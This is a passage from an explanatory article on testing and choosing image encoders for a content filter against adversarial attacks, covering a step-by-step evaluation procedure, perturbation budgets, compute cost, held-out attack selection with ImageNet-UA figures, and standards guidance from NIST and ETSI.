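A platform could also send each picture to one of the two encoders at random. If both are equally likely to be picked, the maximum regret over the eight attacks drops to about 19 points, half of what either encoder has alone. But an uploader whose picture is blocked can resubmit it until it reaches the encoder that is weaker against that attack. Blocking a picture if either encoder flags it prevents this but takes twice the computation.

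### A testing procedure

The platform can get more reliable figures for its own task by working through the following steps in order.

1. Write down the plausible attackers: what they want, what they know, how many attempts they get and how much damage to the picture they tolerate. Without this step, the list of attacks tends to come from whichever software library is handy. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The study didn't cover pages that had fooled the detector completely, so more sophisticated attacks may have gone unnoticed. Still,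 the platform should test simple edits as well as gradient attacks.

2. Shortlist encoders that differ in pretraining, and include at least one hardened model. Encoders from the same family often share weaknesses, so five versions of CLIP offer less choice than they seem to. Size alone is a poor basis for the shortlist. When Dai and colleagues used perceptual adversarial training on four ResNets, the two smaller ones generally had higher clean accuracy and did better across the range of attacks than the two larger ones. They suggest that the larger networks overfitted to the training attack.

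3. Adapt each encoder to the task in the way the platform intends to use it, with the same data and tuning time for each. As the previous section showed, a ranking of frozen encoders may not hold after full fine-tuning. The platform should also test the exact version it will run. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which engineers call quantisation, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can reduce robustness.

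4. Attack the whole system and, separately, the embedding. Attacking the whole system shows what someone with full knowledge could do, while attacking the embedding represents an uploader who has only the public encoder. The attack should account for every processing step, such as resizing and compression, and should include combinations of changes. Vassilev and colleagues recommend strong adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker tests.

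5. Test each attack at several budgets, from barely visible to the most that the attackers in step 1 would accept. As earlier examples showed, a single budget can hide a collapse just beyond it or a failed search.

6. Hold back some types of attack until the end. The platform will adjust its heads, thresholds and shortlist in response to the attacks it sees, so its results on those attacks will become too optimistic.

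7. Report accuracy under each attack, as well as union accuracy. The separate figures allow other people to apply their own decision rule, and union accuracy shows what an attacker who can switch attacks would achieve.

8. Retest when new attacks appear. The platform should add each new attack to the list and keep the old ones, because a retrained head can lose its resistance to earlier attacks. Moderators should also check a random sample of pictures that the filter accepted. A successful attack leaves no flag, so the filter's own records won't show it.

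### Budgets and the cost of testing

*RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifiers, avoids relying on one budget by using the whole curve. For $n$ test images, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation with which the attack fools the model on image $i$. The curve is

$$P(D) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i \le D}{n},$$

so $P(D)$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong when the attacker has a budget of $D$. $P(0)$ is the error rate on clean images. A score at one budget is a single point on this curve, and the choice of that point is somewhat arbitrary. If the curves of two encoders cross, the ranking depends on the budget, and the platform has to decide which budgets its attackers can afford to use.

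An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve in one run. Most attacks in ImageNet-UA use a fixed budget, so the platform has to run them once for each point on the curve.

Testing five encoders against twelve types of attack, at four budgets and on two targets (the system and the embedding), takes 480 runs. With 1,000 images and 50 search steps each, that is 24 million forward-backward passes through an encoder. *RoBIC* rejects running a large set of attacks on every image because of the computation required. Dai and colleagues ran 180 attacks on each of their 16 models, but they used only two of AutoAttack's four searches to save time and tested only small CIFAR-10 images.

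The platform can save computation by starting with 200 pictures and two budgets per attack, then dropping encoders that are clearly worse. But small samples can't reliably rank encoders with similar accuracy. For an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points with 200 pictures and 1.4 with 1,000. Using the same pictures for every encoder usually makes the comparison more precise, because the encoders tend to fail on the same ones.

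Testing only $\ell_\infty$ attacks to save computation would be a mistake. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, mean accuracy across several pixel norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks. These tests all use pixel budgets, so adding warps or overlays could widen the gap.

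Even a small test should include warps, because attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist for the 16 models that Dai and colleagues compared. The best model against elastic warps reached only 38% of the accuracy of networks trained on those warps, and it ranked seventh by average score.

### Choosing with held-out attacks

To use held-out attacks properly, the platform needs three separate groups of attacks. It hardens the encoder or head against the first, uses the second to choose between encoders and settings, and runs the third only once, on the final choice.

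The groups should contain different families of attack. An $\ell_2$ attack is a weak test of a model chosen for its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, and Fog is similar to Snow. Versions of the same attack with different budgets are even less independent.

The ImageNet-UA results give a rough idea of how well this kind of selection works. Suppose a platform chose among the ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list, using the mean over seven of the eight core attacks, and then faced the eighth. Repeating this for each attack gives the following results, in percent.

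| Held-out attack | Model chosen from the other seven | Its accuracy on the held-out attack | Best accuracy among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | DINOv2 | 14.3 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | hardened ViT-B | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | DINOv2 | 39.7 | 47.9 |
| Glitch | DINOv2 | 17.7 | 23.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | hardened ViT-B | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | DINOv2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Snow | DINOv2 | 14.2 | 30.2 |
| Gabor | DINOv2 | 29.9 | 32.0 |
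| Mean | | 20.9 | 36.6 |

Choosing a model at random would give an average of 15.9%. Selecting a model by its results on seven attacks therefore gains 5 points on the held-out eighth, while always picking the best model for the eighth would gain almost 21. The selected model was the best of the ten on the held-out attack only once.

These figures probably understate the method slightly. When two models are nearly tied, leaving out an attack that one of them resists better makes the method choose the other, as happened with Elastic and Kaleidoscope. Ten models and eight attacks are also a small sample, and the random average includes some old and weak networks. Still, the results suggest that good performance on known attacks is useful but weak evidence of performance on a new one. The largest losses were on JPEG and Kaleidoscope, the attacks on which the two leading models differ most.

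A platform can reduce this risk by looking at the spread of an encoder's scores as well as their mean. If an encoder does very well under some attacks and very badly under others, the next attack could easily be one it handles badly.

### Overfitting to the test attacks

Any set of attacks can lose its value as a test if it influences how an encoder is chosen or trained. If a platform changes its encoder because of poor results on the final attacks, those attacks have become part of the selection process. Developers of public encoders may also train against well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang, Sun and colleagues advised defenders not to train on the benchmark's six attacks, though they encouraged training on others. They also acknowledged that the benchmark can't guarantee robustness to every conceivable attack.

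The platform can slow this process down by keeping some attacks private, asking a separate team to design the final ones, and replacing them after each use. New attacks can be simple, such as a different overlay pattern or a new combination of cropping and recolouring, as long as people can still recognise the picture.

None of these measures fully solves the problem that an attacker may use an attack no team thought of. But every method of choosing an encoder has this problem, including picking the most accurate one on clean images. Testing against a varied set of attacks at least rules out encoders with weaknesses that are easy to find. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing before deployment can block many routes of attack and make attacks take more effort than some attackers are willing to put in.

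### Guidance from standards bodies

Official guidance supports much of this procedure but doesn't settle which encoder to choose. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and the limits of the defences. They make no recommendation about acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application.

They do recommend measuring competing qualities together and comparing defences on a Pareto plot, which has one quality on each axis. An option is inefficient if another is better on one axis and no worse on the other. When the axes are clean accuracy and $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, neither DINOv2 nor the hardened ViT-B is inefficient relative to the other. The ResNet-50 hardened at 8/255 is inefficient because the ViT-B has higher clean accuracy (76.8% to 54.5%) and higher $\ell_\infty$ accuracy (57.1% to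 38.9%). A Pareto plot can therefore shorten the list, but the platform still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining options.

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a formal standard in December 2025. It sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. They include evaluating threats, securing the supply chain, testing, regular security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour. These correspond closely to the first and last steps of the procedure, and a public encoder is part of the filter's supply chain. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. It doesn't apply to academics who build systems only for research.

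A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples more directly, along with attacks on training data and confidentiality. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal. The platform would still have to state the goal, including which attackers it wants to stop and how often it can tolerate failure.

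Vassilev and colleagues also advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing. For the content filter, these could include human review of uploads from new accounts, limits on repeated attempts, and a quick way for victims to report pictures that got through. These measures help to some extent against any perturbation, so they are especially useful when the platform can't predict the attack.
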